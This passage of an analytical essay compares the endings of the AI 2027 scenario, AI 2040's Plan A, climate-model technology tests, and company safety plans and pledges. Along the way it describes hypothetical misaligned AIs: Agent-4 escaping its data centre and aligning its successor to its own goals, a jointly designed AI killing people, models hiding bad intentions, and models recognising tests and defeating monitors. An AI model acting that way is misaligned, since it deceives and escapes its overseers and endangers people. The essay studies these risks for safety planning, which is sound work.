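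### The same vote without the breakthrough

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the misalignment. Both endings then include a robot economy, a military build-up, and a treaty under which the United States and China replace their AIs with a jointly designed system called Consensus-1.

| | Race | Slowdown |
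|---|---|---|
| Who uses Agent-4's discoveries about neural networks | Agent-4, to make its successor serve its own goals | OpenBrain's researchers |
| Leading American AI in mid-2028 | Agent-5, misaligned | Safer-4, aligned |
| Leading Chinese AI | Misaligned | Misaligned |
| US–China treaty | 2029, between two misaligned AIs | July 2028, between an aligned and a misaligned AI |
| Outcome | Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone in mid-2030 | People survive, though a small committee may keep control of the AI |

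Whether the American AI is aligned accounts for most of the difference between the two endings. AIs negotiate a treaty in both, but because their goals differ, people are protected under the treaty in one ending and killed in the race ending. Both endings also include faster deployment, better advice and economic growth, but these don't save anyone in the race ending.

The two endings differ less in technical knowledge than one might expect. In the race ending, Agent-4 also achieves an alignment breakthrough by working out how to build a successor that reliably serves its own goals. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that this research is very similar to what would be needed to align the successor with OpenBrain's intentions. A scenario model that recorded only the growth of alignment knowledge would therefore show rapid progress in both endings. To distinguish them, it would also have to record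 whether people have that knowledge and can use it.

The two endings also differ in how much human judgment limits the pace of alignment research. After the vote to race, OpenBrain's ten or so alignment researchers can test ideas quickly with the help of an older model, Agent-3. But they cannot rely on it to tell a good solution from one that merely looks good, so they are limited by their own judgment. In the slowdown ending, a much larger team and AI reasoning that people can read remove most of that limit within three months.

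The two endings differ in the committee's vote as well as in the breakthrough, so comparing them does not fully isolate the breakthrough's effect. Isolating it would require a third ending in which the committee votes to slow down but researchers fail to align Safer-2 in time. Without that ending, readers may credit the decision to slow down with a result that also required a breakthrough.

### "Wildly optimistic miracles"

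The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *Thoughts on AI 2027* on its website as the personal view of the reviewer, who admires the scenario but considers its race ending the only realistic one. The reviewer writes that the slowdown ending contains "wildly optimistic miracles", but adds that the scenario's authors did not mean it to be realistic and that exercises in hope are worthwhile if clearly labelled. The authors do include such a label, although the reviewer thinks the ending is even less realistic than they do.

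Many of the reviewer's objections concern events that have to happen before the alignment work can succeed:

- Agent-4 would probably have read *AI 2027* and would expect the committee to shut it down. It would have escaped from its data centre or prepared some other defence in advance.
- Political leaders are used to managing people. They would probably ask for better oversight of the AI instead of a fundamentally different kind of AI.
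- If one country went back to weaker models, its rival would overtake it. If both paused, some developers would take their models to other countries, so only a global moratorium seems likely to work.

If the reviewer is right about these points, faster safety research would not make the ending plausible, because OpenBrain would never get three uninterrupted months to do it.

The MIRI reviewer approves of readable reasoning, and of not training a model to make its thoughts look good. A further objection to the breakthrough, however, is that OpenBrain tries many training methods and keeps the models whose reasoning looks aligned. This selection favours models that hide their bad intentions well, even if nobody trains directly on the reasoning. If, for illustration, one method in a hundred produces an aligned model, and 5 percent of the misaligned models look aligned to reviewers, about five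 in six of the models that pass are misaligned. Trying more methods produces more candidates but does not improve that ratio. Better detection would improve it, and in the story the detector always works well enough.

The ending also depends on readable models being extremely capable. Safer-1 is much weaker than Agent-4, but Safer-2 matches the October version of Agent-4 while still reasoning in English. Writing every thought in words may restrict how much information a model can carry from one step to the next. If AI can reach superhuman research ability only through neuralese or something like it, OpenBrain would first have to invent another architecture that is both powerful and readable. Nobody knows what that would be or how well it would scale. The alignment method could then work as described but still come too late, because the models it works on would be too weak to keep up with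 DeepCent.

### Ten years in *AI 2040*

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, replaces the three months with about ten years. The group calls its scenario Plan A because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The group's website calls the plan "the least bad plan we currently know of".

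Ten years is 40 times as long as three months, so the same alignment progress would require one fortieth of the monthly rate. A decade at a tenth of Gan's fitted rate would add as much safety knowledge as one year at the full rate. A long delay can therefore make up for very slow research, unless the research is so slow that even a decade adds little or the models available in the meantime are too dangerous.

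Most of this time comes from Plan A's assumption that China joins the slowdown, so the US lead over China no longer limits the delay to about a year. In *Introducing Plan A*, a personal account, project contributor Scott Alexander calls the joint regulatory regime with China the linchpin of the plan. In his account, a series of alarming AI advances convinces the American government that it will have no control over events while the race continues. A wise president then proposes the regime, and China agrees.

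The plan is also meant to make each year of safety research more productive. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises a proposal the group calls total research transparency, under which data centres that train frontier models would publish their architectures, training methods and alignment techniques, while data centres that serve customers would stay private. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model. Researchers elsewhere could then check the companies' claims and build on their safety work. A separate rule against rapid, AI-driven leaps in capability would keep progress closer to its historical pace.

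Openness could also speed up capability research. Complete publication slows the race in Gan's model of competing labs, but the model leaves out researchers outside the agreement. One commenter on the LessWrong announcement expects that free publication would help somebody find a much more efficient learning algorithm, which could make AI superhuman even on modest hardware. Rules for giant data centres would then not be enough. The commenter would restrict advanced research to people with a security clearance and punish them for spreading it.

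The reply was that Plan A already includes significant attempts to slow algorithmic progress. Secrecy would also make it harder for the public to assess the risks and the companies' arguments that their systems are safe. Another participant pointed out that if only the two governments knew of an extremely efficient algorithm, each could run a superintelligence without the other's knowledge. The disagreement depends partly on whether such an algorithm exists. One commenter guessed that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute, which would make a breakthrough on modest hardware less likely. But another noted that AI progress in Plan A comes mostly from more compute, while the rules slow algorithmic progress. A discovery made despite those rules could have a larger effect because so many chips would be available to run it.

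One commenter on the AI Futures Project's plan questioned how quickly alignment research can progress. The commenter suspects that humanity may be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon, in which case another decade of research by people of today's ability might achieve almost nothing. The commenter would wait longer and use the time to increase human intelligence, so that later researchers could make progress that present ones cannot. One of the plan's authors replied that raising the intelligence of most people would take at least 30 years, and that more intelligent people might also build superintelligence sooner. The author sees other ways to prepare, such as improving public understanding and making developers prove that their systems are safe.

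One author's reply in an Alignment Forum discussion of *AI 2040* shows how much its Plan A relies on progress that nobody can promise. A commenter had asked about making AI systems competent at philosophy, which may matter if people hand difficult judgments to them. The author agreed that this might be very hard and might not happen by default, and wished the team had thought about it more carefully. In Plan A, many people have access to roughly human-level AI for many years and will "(hopefully) make progress on this". This is a more modest assumption than a breakthrough in a particular month, but it still requires a rate of progress well above zero on the hardest part of the problem.

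Plan A does not claim to settle how long the delay should be. It includes a more drastic option, Plan S, which one commenter describes as an attempt to gain more than 25 years. One author wrote that Plan S might be even better than Plan A. Someone who worked on the project for months would prefer Plan S, or a version of Plan A that restricts the chip supply and lets algorithms improve, which the commenter thinks could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. A reader in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum doubts that the scenario would persuade policymakers, because much of it seems too strange.

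### Assuming that alignment is solved

A scenario can also assume the breakthrough. *From AGI to ASI* (June 2026) openly assumes that researchers will solve alignment so that it can study other questions. This is legitimate, just as an engineer may assume that a bridge will stand when estimating how much traffic it will carry. The estimate is useful even if the engineer knows nothing about the steel, but it doesn't show that the bridge is safe to open.

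In the four governance scenarios it published in May 2025, by contrast, MIRI judges most paths by the chance that alignment will not be solved. Even a path with large economic benefits can be unacceptable, because those benefits arrive only if the AI stays under control.

The two approaches address different factors in the overall chance of a good outcome. Suppose a study assumes alignment is solved and finds a 90 percent chance of a good outcome, but alignment has a 50 percent chance of being solved in time. If failure always ends badly, the overall chance of a good outcome is 45 percent. A policy that raised the first figure to 95 percent but lowered the second to 40 percent would look better in the study, yet it would reduce the overall chance to 38 percent. Assuming alignment is therefore safe for comparing policies only if they leave the chance of solving it unchanged. The speed of AI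 development affects that chance directly, so the assumption is unsafe for deciding how fast to develop AI.

### *AI 2027* with the breakthrough a year late

Moving one event is enough to sketch the missing third ending of *AI 2027*. In this version, the committee still votes to slow down in October 2027, but researchers don't find the training method that produces Safer-2 until January 2029. The original plot works up to December 2027 and then starts to fail. By then, OpenBrain has built Safer-1, the President has shut down the trailing American projects and sold OpenBrain most of their chips, and DeepCent has caught up.

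| Original event | What changes if Safer-2 is a year late |
|---|---|
| February 2028: Safer-3 makes AI research 200 times as fast, and DeepCent's model makes it 150 times as fast | Safer-3 does not exist, so DeepCent probably takes the lead |
| February 2028: the President decides to race for victory | He no longer has the stronger AI on which that decision relied |
| April 2028: Safer-4 becomes an aligned superintelligence | OpenBrain has no aligned system that could oversee one |
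| July 2028: Safer-4 negotiates a treaty from a position of strength | No aligned AI takes part, and the American side is weaker |
| November 2028: the Vice President wins the election after the treaty revives his campaign | He loses the main reason for his recovery in the polls |
| 2030: China's AI helps to overthrow its government under the secret terms of the treaty | There is no such treaty to carry out |

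A much shorter delay might be enough to stop the plot from working. DeepCent has already caught up in December, and its model is close behind Safer-3 in February. OpenBrain has five times as much compute, but Safer-1 at first makes research only 20 times as fast. American cyberattacks would also slow DeepCent less. In the original ending, the slowdown they cause grows from about 25 percent in December to 40 percent in February, partly because OpenBrain's AI has improved.

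OpenBrain could return to powerful systems that people cannot read, but it would then face the same danger as in the race ending, a few months later and with more evidence of what can go wrong. If it kept using Safer-1, its own AI might remain under control while DeepCent's misaligned system became superintelligent. Further training might also improve Safer-1 enough to keep up, but the story gives no reason to expect this before OpenBrain's researchers understand how to align it.

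A verified treaty that began in December 2027 and lasted through 2028 could still make the slowdown ending possible, because researchers could finish Safer-2 a year late without falling behind. In the original story, China wants both countries to slow down that month because it fears the American advantage in chips, but neither government trusts the other enough to agree. As DeepCent pulled ahead, China would have less reason to sign, unless its leaders took their suspicions about their own AI more seriously. The slowdown ending therefore needs either the alignment breakthrough by about January 2028 or a diplomatic breakthrough before it. In Plan A, where the diplomatic breakthrough comes first, the same one-year delay would use up about a tenth of the extra time.

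## How climate scenarios handled technology that did not yet exist

Delaying one discovery in *AI 2027* shows how much of the plot depends on it. Many climate scenarios for limiting global warming similarly relied on technology that hardly existed, and researchers developed a standard test of how much the scenarios depended on it. They published the main results more than ten years ago, so their assumptions can now be compared with what has happened since.

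### Taking a technology away

Most climate scenarios come from integrated assessment models, which link energy use, land use and the economy to the climate. A modeller sets a target for greenhouse gases, and the model calculates the cheapest way to reach it. The IPCC collected about 900 such scenarios for its Fifth Assessment Report in 2014. For at least a 66 percent chance of keeping warming below 2 °C, greenhouse gases had to end the century at the equivalent of about 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide. The level in 2011 was already about 430.

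Most scenarios with this target therefore exceeded it for decades and came back down later by removing carbon dioxide from the air. The usual method was bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS). Plants absorb carbon dioxide as they grow, a power station or factory uses them for energy, and the operator captures the carbon dioxide released and stores it underground. Carbon capture and storage (CCS) can also reduce emissions from fossil fuels, but only the version with plants takes carbon dioxide out of the air.

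In a technology-restricted run, the modeller removes or limits one technology, keeps the target, and runs the model to see whether the target can be met another way. The rise in cost shows how much the original scenario depended on that technology. *The role of technology for achieving climate policy objectives* (Kriegler, Weyant and colleagues, 2014) reports the results of EMF27, a large comparison of such runs across 18 models. The table combines the paper's count of successful models with the cost increases that the IPCC published.

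| Restriction | Rise in cost, 450 target | Rise in cost, 550 target | Models that reached 450 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carbon capture and storage | 138 percent (29 to 297) | 39 percent | 4 of 11 |
| Bioenergy limited to 100 exajoules a year | 64 percent (44 to 78) | 18 percent | 9 of 11 |
| No new nuclear plants after those under construction | 7 percent (4 to 18) | 13 percent | 9 of 10 |
| Solar and wind limited to 20 percent of electricity | 6 percent (2 to 29) | 8 percent | 9 of 10 |
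| All of these limits together | No solution | Not given | 0 of 10 |

(Medians for the total cost from 2015 to 2100, with later costs discounted at 5 percent a year. The ranges in brackets leave out roughly the lowest and highest sixth of the scenarios.)

If reaching the strict target would take 2 percent of economic output with every technology available, it would take about 4.8 percent without carbon capture (a 138 percent rise) but only about 2.1 percent with a nuclear phase-out. The limits were not extreme, since the bioenergy cap still allowed more than five times the roughly 18 exajoules of modern bioenergy that the world used in 2008.

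Kriegler and colleagues attribute the large differences to some technologies being easier to replace than others. Electricity has many low-carbon sources, so wind power can replace nuclear power in a model that excludes it. Transport and industry have fewer alternatives. Bioenergy and carbon capture help with both, and together they can offset emissions from any part of the economy, including those from decades earlier.

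Limiting technologies one at a time can therefore make a plan look more robust than it is. Nine of ten models met the target without new nuclear plants, and nine of ten met it with little solar and wind, but none met it with all the limits at once. The results also depend on how strict the target is. All twelve models run without carbon capture met a target of 550 parts per million.

Excluding a technology from a model also changes the model's near-term results. A model that includes carbon removal can allow more emissions in the next few decades and compensate later, so excluding it means emissions have to fall sooner. An assumption about technology in 2070 can therefore change the policy recommended for 2030, long before anyone knows whether the technology works.

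### Models that found no solution

The figure of 138 percent is the median of only four scenarios, all from models that could meet the strict target without carbon capture. In EMF27, seven of the eleven models tested under those conditions found no solution and so produced no cost estimate. If all eleven were ranked from lowest to highest cost, with those seven placed last, the middle model would be one with no solution.

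According to *Assessing the Feasibility of Global Long-Term Mitigation Scenarios*, the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report noted that its ranges might understate costs for this reason. The report's chapter on scenarios, *Assessing Transformation Pathways*, also warned that many models cannot reach 450 parts per million without key technologies, which the cost column alone does not show.

The same problem may partly explain an odd result in the nuclear row, where a phase-out raises costs by 7 percent under the strict target but by 13 percent under the looser one. The strict target is more expensive to begin with, so the same extra expense is a smaller percentage of the total. But the two medians also come from different sets of scenarios, and the table does not show how much of the difference comes from models dropping out.

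A model's failure to find a solution does not prove that a target is impossible. Kriegler and colleagues point out that "feasible" can mean that some set of actions would reach the target, that a particular model can find such a set, or that voters and governments would accept it. After excluding failures caused by unrelated numerical errors, they treat a missing solution as a sign that the target is out of reach under that model's assumptions. The share of models that fail gives a rough idea of how much harder a restriction makes the target to reach.

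The same bias can easily enter an AI scenario. Suppose a modeller runs a scenario 100 times with different rates of safety research, and researchers solve alignment in 40 of the runs, after an average delay of three years. That average leaves out the 60 runs in which nobody solved alignment, so it is useful only alongside the number of failures.

### Removal in the scenarios and in the world

Fuss, Canadell and colleagues (2014) found in *Betting on negative emissions* that 101 of the IPCC's 116 scenarios ending near 450 parts per million needed net negative emissions (removing more carbon dioxide than people emit) in the second half of the century. In a separate count, the climate scientist Kevin Anderson found that 344 of 400 scenarios with at least an even chance of staying within 2 °C assumed large-scale removal, according to Skeptical Science's *The Road to Two Degrees, Part One*. In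 the other 56, global emissions peaked in 2010, which did not happen.

In the scenarios consistent with limiting warming to 2 °C, bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) removes between 2 and 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2050. Smith, Grassi and colleagues (2026), in *Current levels of CDR*, estimate that BECCS removed 0.51 million tonnes in 2025. To reach the lower end of the range, annual removal would have to grow nearly 4,000-fold, or by 39 percent a year for 25 years. Reaching the upper end would take growth of 48 percent a year.

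BECCS, by contrast, has recently fallen from 0.61 million tonnes in 2023. Only three plants were operating in 2025, all in the United States. One, in Illinois, stopped injecting carbon dioxide for almost a year after its operators detected fluid moving in the storage reservoir. The estimate excludes plants that use the captured carbon dioxide to extract more oil.

Other new methods have done better than BECCS. Together with BECCS, they removed about 2 million tonnes in 2025. The total grew by an average of 36 percent a year from 2020, mostly because of biochar, a form of charcoal that stores carbon from plants. That is close to the growth rate BECCS needs, but it lasted only five years and started from a tiny base, while BECCS would have to sustain it for 25 years. Smith and colleagues calculate that projects now operating or under construction will have a capacity of about 8.4 million tonnes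 by 2030. In recent years, however, actual increases have reached only a fifth of projected capacity.

New and restored forests remove far more, about 2.2 billion tonnes a year. They already removed carbon at about that rate in the mid-2010s, so this isn't a late success for the technology the scenarios assumed. Forests also stop adding to their stored carbon as they mature, and a fire can release it.

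The shortfall does not yet refute the 2014 scenarios, since most of their carbon dioxide removal comes after 2050. Later scenarios still rely on removal. In The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal's *Executive summary* (2026), every scenario compatible with the Paris Agreement uses both forests and newer methods. Carbon Brief's *The current state of carbon dioxide removal around the world* reports that total removal would have to rise about fourfold by 2050, to 8.75 billion tonnes a year, to meet the agreement's more ambitious 1.5 °C goal.

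### Whether to count on carbon removal

Fuss and colleagues warned in 2014 that BECCS might become a "dangerous distraction". It would need at least 100 exajoules of plant energy a year by 2050, and perhaps more than 300, which could compete with food and wildlife for land. The oceans and land might also release some carbon as people removed it from the air, so more would have to be removed. Nobody had established what BECCS would cost at full scale or whether the public would accept it.

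They called for research and pilot projects on carbon removal rather than abandoning it. Some emissions from farming, industry and transport are very hard to eliminate, and scenarios without removal are substantially more expensive. New methods also take a long time to scale up, so giving up on them early could close off an option that later generations need.

In *The trouble with negative emissions* (2016), Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters called reliance on carbon removal an unjust and high-stakes gamble, because the people who would suffer if it failed are mostly not the ones who benefit from delay. They argued that governments should cut emissions on the assumption that removal will not work at scale. Klaus Lackner and colleagues replied that describing removal this way would sideline technologies the world may need. Both sides supported the research but disagreed about whether governments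 should include its results in their plans before those results exist.

In 2014, Fuss and colleagues put the remaining carbon budget for a 66 percent chance of staying below 2 °C at 1,200 billion tonnes from 2015, about 30 years of emissions at the current level. Some scenarios assumed that 1,000 billion tonnes would be removed over the century, which nearly doubled the budget to 2,200 billion tonnes. If a government planning for the whole world allowed that much and removal failed completely, the world would exceed the original budget by 1,000 billion tonnes, and it would be too late to emit less. If the government instead kept emissions to 1,200 billion tonnes and removal worked, it would have spent more than necessary but could still use removal to reduce warming further.

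A plan based on average carbon removal can still exceed the carbon budget. If full success and complete failure are equally likely, average removal is 500 billion tonnes, and the plan allows emissions of 1,700 billion. That leaves a 50% chance of exceeding the budget by 500 billion tonnes. In *The policy implications of an uncertain carbon dioxide removal potential* (2021), Neil Grant and colleagues concluded that uncertainty about removal is a reason to cut emissions faster in the near term than a government would if it knew the removal was coming. This advice treats early cuts as insurance and does not assume that removal is useless.

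The IPCC's table also shows that delay raised costs. For targets of roughly 450 to 500 parts per million, scenarios with moderate emissions in 2030 had 28 percent higher costs between 2030 and 2050 than scenarios in which action began at once. If annual emissions in 2030 were above 55 billion tonnes, costs were 44 percent higher. The delayed scenarios also depended more on carbon removal, and many models could not keep warming near 2 °C when 2030 emissions were that high.

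In 2020, Duncan McLaren and Nils Markusson traced climate policy since the early 1990s through a series of technological promises, including energy efficiency, nuclear power, carbon capture, BECCS and, most recently, capturing carbon dioxide directly from the air. In their account, each promise made a later deadline seem acceptable, and when one promise fell short, another replaced it. The pattern suggests that the promises caused delays, but this is difficult to show. Governments had other reasons to put off expensive emissions cuts, and nobody can observe what they would have done if the models had left the technologies out.

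### The technology that did better than expected

Modellers can also underestimate technological progress. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), Rupert Way and colleagues examined 2,905 integrated assessment model projections of how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was a fall of 2.6 percent a year, and none was as high as 6 percent. The actual fall was about 15 percent a year. Over ten years, 2.6 percent a year lowers costs by 23 percent, 6 percent a year by 46 percent, and 15 percent a year by 80 percent.

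An error like this also distorts technology-restricted runs. In the table above, limiting solar and wind raised costs by only 6 percent. If a model assumes that solar power will stay expensive, it will build little of it even without a limit, so adding one barely changes the total cost. With panels at a fifth of their old price, the same limit would probably matter more. A restricted run measures how much a model relies on a technology under the model's assumptions, which can be wrong about the technology's value as well as its availability.

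Only one of the eight technology variants in EMF27 was purely optimistic. It assumed that energy use per unit of economic output would fall about 50 percent faster, which lowered costs considerably. None of the variants made solar power cheaper. Testing only for technological failure would have prepared governments for the absence of carbon capture but not for very cheap solar panels.

Manufacturers make solar panels by the million and can improve each new batch, while a BECCS plant is a large project that needs its own fuel supply and storage site. This may help explain their different records. Safety research with quick, reliable tests is somewhat like making panels, while research that people can check only by deploying a powerful system is more like building a BECCS plant. The analogy is loose, but it is a reason to vary the rate of progress separately for different kinds of safety research.

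### What carries over to AI safety

An AI modeller can copy the basic procedure by removing the assumed breakthrough, keeping the goal, and checking whether anything else can reach it. Gan's runs with zero safety productivity do this. He also found that when productivity is below 0.57 of its fitted value, no rule can meet both the risk ceiling and the deadline, which corresponds to a climate model finding no solution.

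All the climate models failed under combined limits, which is a warning for plans with several layers of protection. Suppose a developer relies on alignment training, monitoring and outside tests. Removing any one might raise the risk only a little, because the other two remain. But if an AI model can recognise when people are testing it, all three may fail together. A modeller should therefore also restrict groups of methods that share a weakness.

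The comparison between models would be harder to repeat for AI. EMF27 gave 18 teams the same restrictions and reported how many failed. AI has only a handful of influential models, and Sarma and colleagues found no systematic effort to reproduce their results. Nobody has compiled a figure for AI like 101 out of 116. Someone could produce a rough one without new models by going through the published scenarios that end well and recording which include an alignment breakthrough, when it happens and how long it takes.

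The most important difference is in measurement. The chemistry of carbon removal is well understood, engineers can estimate its costs, and a tonne of carbon dioxide is the same everywhere. Counting is still hard. Smith and colleagues have to decide, for example, how much of a forest's growth is due to people and how much to extra carbon dioxide in the air. But they can check the answer with two largely independent methods, which give 2.2 and 2.1 billion tonnes a year. For safety research, the yields in Gan's model varied fourfold depending on how the same regime was represented, and there is no second method to check them.

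This also makes restrictions harder to define. "No carbon capture" means the same thing in every climate model, but "half as much safety progress" has a definite meaning only within a particular model, and even Gan's model has two conventions for it. Partial success is another difficulty. If carbon removal reaches half its planned scale, it still removes half the planned carbon, whereas half of an alignment solution might prevent half of the danger or almost none of it.

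Climate planners also have more time to notice a mistake. They can see 25 years before 2050 that BECCS is far behind, and governments can still respond by cutting emissions faster, at a higher price. In Gan's scenario, most of the danger comes in the last three months of an 18-month takeoff. Even then, the lab may not notice a shortfall in safety research if it has accepted a wrong result.

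## Plans that depend on a breakthrough nobody has made

Climate modellers can remove carbon capture from a scenario because it is a named input. An assumed advance in AI safety is harder to remove from a real plan, because planners often state it as a condition at first, then stop mentioning it as other people come to rely on it. If the advance then comes late, the plan may have no alternative.

### How an assumption becomes a premise

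Suppose a company wants an AI system to do most of its programming and asks its researchers whether that would be safe. An assumption could then become a premise in four steps:

1. The researchers report that the system is safe to use if a monitor catches 99 percent of its attempts at sabotage. The best monitor so far catches 80 percent.
2. A summary for executives says that the company can use the system safely with monitoring. It leaves out the 99 percent.
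3. The company signs contracts that depend on the system and sets a launch date.
4. Managers move staff away from containment, which limits what the system can reach, because monitoring seems to have solved the problem.

Even if nobody in this example lies, a weak monitor does far more harm after the fourth step than after the first, because by then the company has made promises and given up its alternative. Climate policy may have followed a similar course, as each promised technology made a later deadline seem acceptable.

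The fourth step can lower the chance of success even if it improves the favoured method. Suppose that monitoring has a 60 percent chance of working if it gets all the staff. Splitting the staff lowers that chance to 50 percent but gives containment a 40 percent chance of working by itself. If the two methods fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 70 percent. The advantage shrinks if they share a weakness.

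### Superalignment

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team to align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set the goal of solving the core technical problems within four years, by July 2027. OpenAI dedicated 20 percent of the compute it had "secured to date" to the effort. It thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade, and that existing alignment methods would not work on it because people could no longer supervise the AI reliably.

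The team planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, run it on vast amounts of compute, and use it to align stronger systems in stages. AI would help people evaluate other AI systems and search for bad behaviour. The team would also deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them. The programme therefore needed an AI that was good at alignment research and a way to tell whether that AI was trustworthy. Experiments in 2026 provide evidence that AI can do alignment research well, but mainly on problems with a clear score.

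In the announcement, OpenAI called the goal incredibly ambitious and said that the company was "not guaranteed to succeed". It added in a footnote that solving the problem included convincing the machine learning and safety community that it had been solved. But OpenAI left the uncertainty out of the opening lines, which said it was starting the team "to solve this problem within four years". The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment* described the goal as something the team "expects" to achieve.

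OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute it had "secured to date", but *AISN 14*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, left out that condition and described the team as "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute". If OpenAI's compute doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 total would be only 1.25 percent of the total four years later.

The team never received even the smaller amount, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work who spoke to Fortune (2024). They said it got far less, through a regular budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter. One of them said the team never learned how the company would count the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 to 2 percent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. On that last reading, nobody could have shown before mid-2026 that the company was behind.

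Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team ten months into its planned four years. The programme never ran at its promised scale, so its end is weak evidence about whether the goal was achievable. But anyone counting on a solution by 2027 now had much less reason to expect one. OpenAI's original announcement contained no plan for that case, only the hope that if the company lacked high confidence in its solutions, its findings would let people "plan appropriately".

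OpenAI no longer plans as if alignment will be solved by a given date. In ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, the company acknowledges that the industry has not solved alignment and does not monitor its systems well enough to keep scaling at the same pace. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published less than eight months before the four-year deadline, OpenAI says it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". During training it therefore relies heavily on monitoring and on sandboxes, closed computing environments that restrict what a model can do, and it trains frontier models without live internet access.

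OpenAI has also become more cautious about automated research. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company as saying that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors without people, "unless and until it can be done safely". This position still allows automated alignment researchers to work under human direction.

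In late November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building a more powerful system. The first threshold would depend on whether the developer can reliably monitor its model. Slow safety research would therefore delay stronger AI, whereas under the 2023 plan it meant missing a deadline.

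A limit on AI capability works only if somebody can measure capability and enforce the limit. OpenAI suggests measuring it partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report on the proposal, notes that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. It adds that outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published and that the proposal does not settle how anyone would enforce the limits.

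### What the plan of 2024 counted on

Outside the companies, many safety researchers also had a plan that relied on progress still to come. *Have we already lost* (2026), a series of LessWrong posts, reconstructs it. The author helped write the blog post that proposed the first company safety policies. As the author understood it in mid-2024, the plan had three steps:

1. Buy time, mainly by getting companies to promise that they would stop if their models became dangerous. A less favoured option was for one company to win a lead of many months and spend it on safety.
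2. Build AI that could make research two or three times as productive, and keep that AI aligned or controlled well enough to use.
3. Turn the AI's work into technical and policy solutions for superintelligence.

The author thinks the third step, which needed the breakthrough, received the least effort. Many people hoped they could "wing it" as AI became more capable. The table compares what the plan counted on with the author's judgment two years later.

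| What the plan counted on | The author's view in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Companies would make promises that allowed for a pause | Most of the policies were weaker than hoped, and many do not mention ending deployment |
| There would be enough time to put AI to work on the problem | AI may automate nearly all coding by 2028 |
| Improvised methods would keep fairly weak AI useful and under control | Practical alignment work has gone somewhat better than expected |
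| Researchers would prepare ambitious approaches that AI could carry forward | None of the ambitious approaches has paid off in a major way |

These failures make one another worse because weaker promises provide less time and faster AI progress uses it up sooner. Success with fairly weak AI is welcome, but the plan needed it only to reach the third step.

*Have we already lost* also describes something close to the fourth step of the earlier example, in which alternatives lose support. It estimates that Anthropic now employs most of the field's safety talent, weighted by skill. This could help if the plan is for a careful company to lead. But if Anthropic is wrong about an important question, fewer skilled people elsewhere are working on a different answer. The paper even says that the safety community hardly exists independently of Anthropic. One commenter called this an exaggeration because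 there are many other safety organisations. Another replied that outsiders work at a disadvantage, since most of the interesting behaviour does not appear in small models.

The author still has some hope, because Anthropic may be able to keep a lead, governments outside the United States may gain influence, and the American public distrusts AI. A commenter objected that the plan belonged to one circle of researchers, around the research centre Constellation, and that others had worked to keep different plans possible. The failures are therefore evidence about only one popular plan.

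### A pledge to pause and its removal

The promises in the first step came from responsible scaling policies, which commit a company to stricter safety measures as its models become more capable. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR introduced the idea in 2023, and the first policy followed that September. Anthropic pioneered these policies and pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Such a pledge protects a plan against slow safety research because the company doesn't need to know when an advance will come, as long as it really will wait for it.

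Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Version 3.0 drops the pledge and relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, February 2026).

The argument for the change is that if a careful company stops while others continue, dangerous AI may arrive almost as soon, and the careful company will have less influence over how it is built. Gan's model of competing labs supports this argument, because in the model restraint by one lab achieves much less than a common rule. OpenAI had already given itself similar flexibility in 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the company can adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without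 comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk does not rise.

Critics point out that the pledge was meant for this situation. According to *Have we already lost*, the original idea was that companies would halt development if they found dangerous capabilities. It calls Anthropic's updated policy "substantially less strict" and concludes that promises by individual companies are unlikely to hold. Transformer headlined its report on the new policy "The end of voluntary pauses".

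Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that safeguards will be inadequate when Anthropic wants to build its next major model, and an even chance that it will then have a significant lead. Anthropic would pause in all of those cases under the old pledge but in only half of them under the new condition, which leaves a 20 percent chance that it goes ahead without adequate safeguards. If Anthropic would have broken the old pledge under pressure anyway, the change adds less risk than this.

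AI companies have continued to pause work voluntarily. OpenAI kept many of its training and testing jobs on hold in the summer of 2026 until it could move them to more secure systems. In September, after further incidents, it paused training and testing of its most capable models. InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, which the company said was unrelated to any safety incident. These pauses are evidence that companies will sometimes stop without an earlier pledge, but not that a company would wait for years if its safety research made no progress.

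### How better safety can lead to more risk

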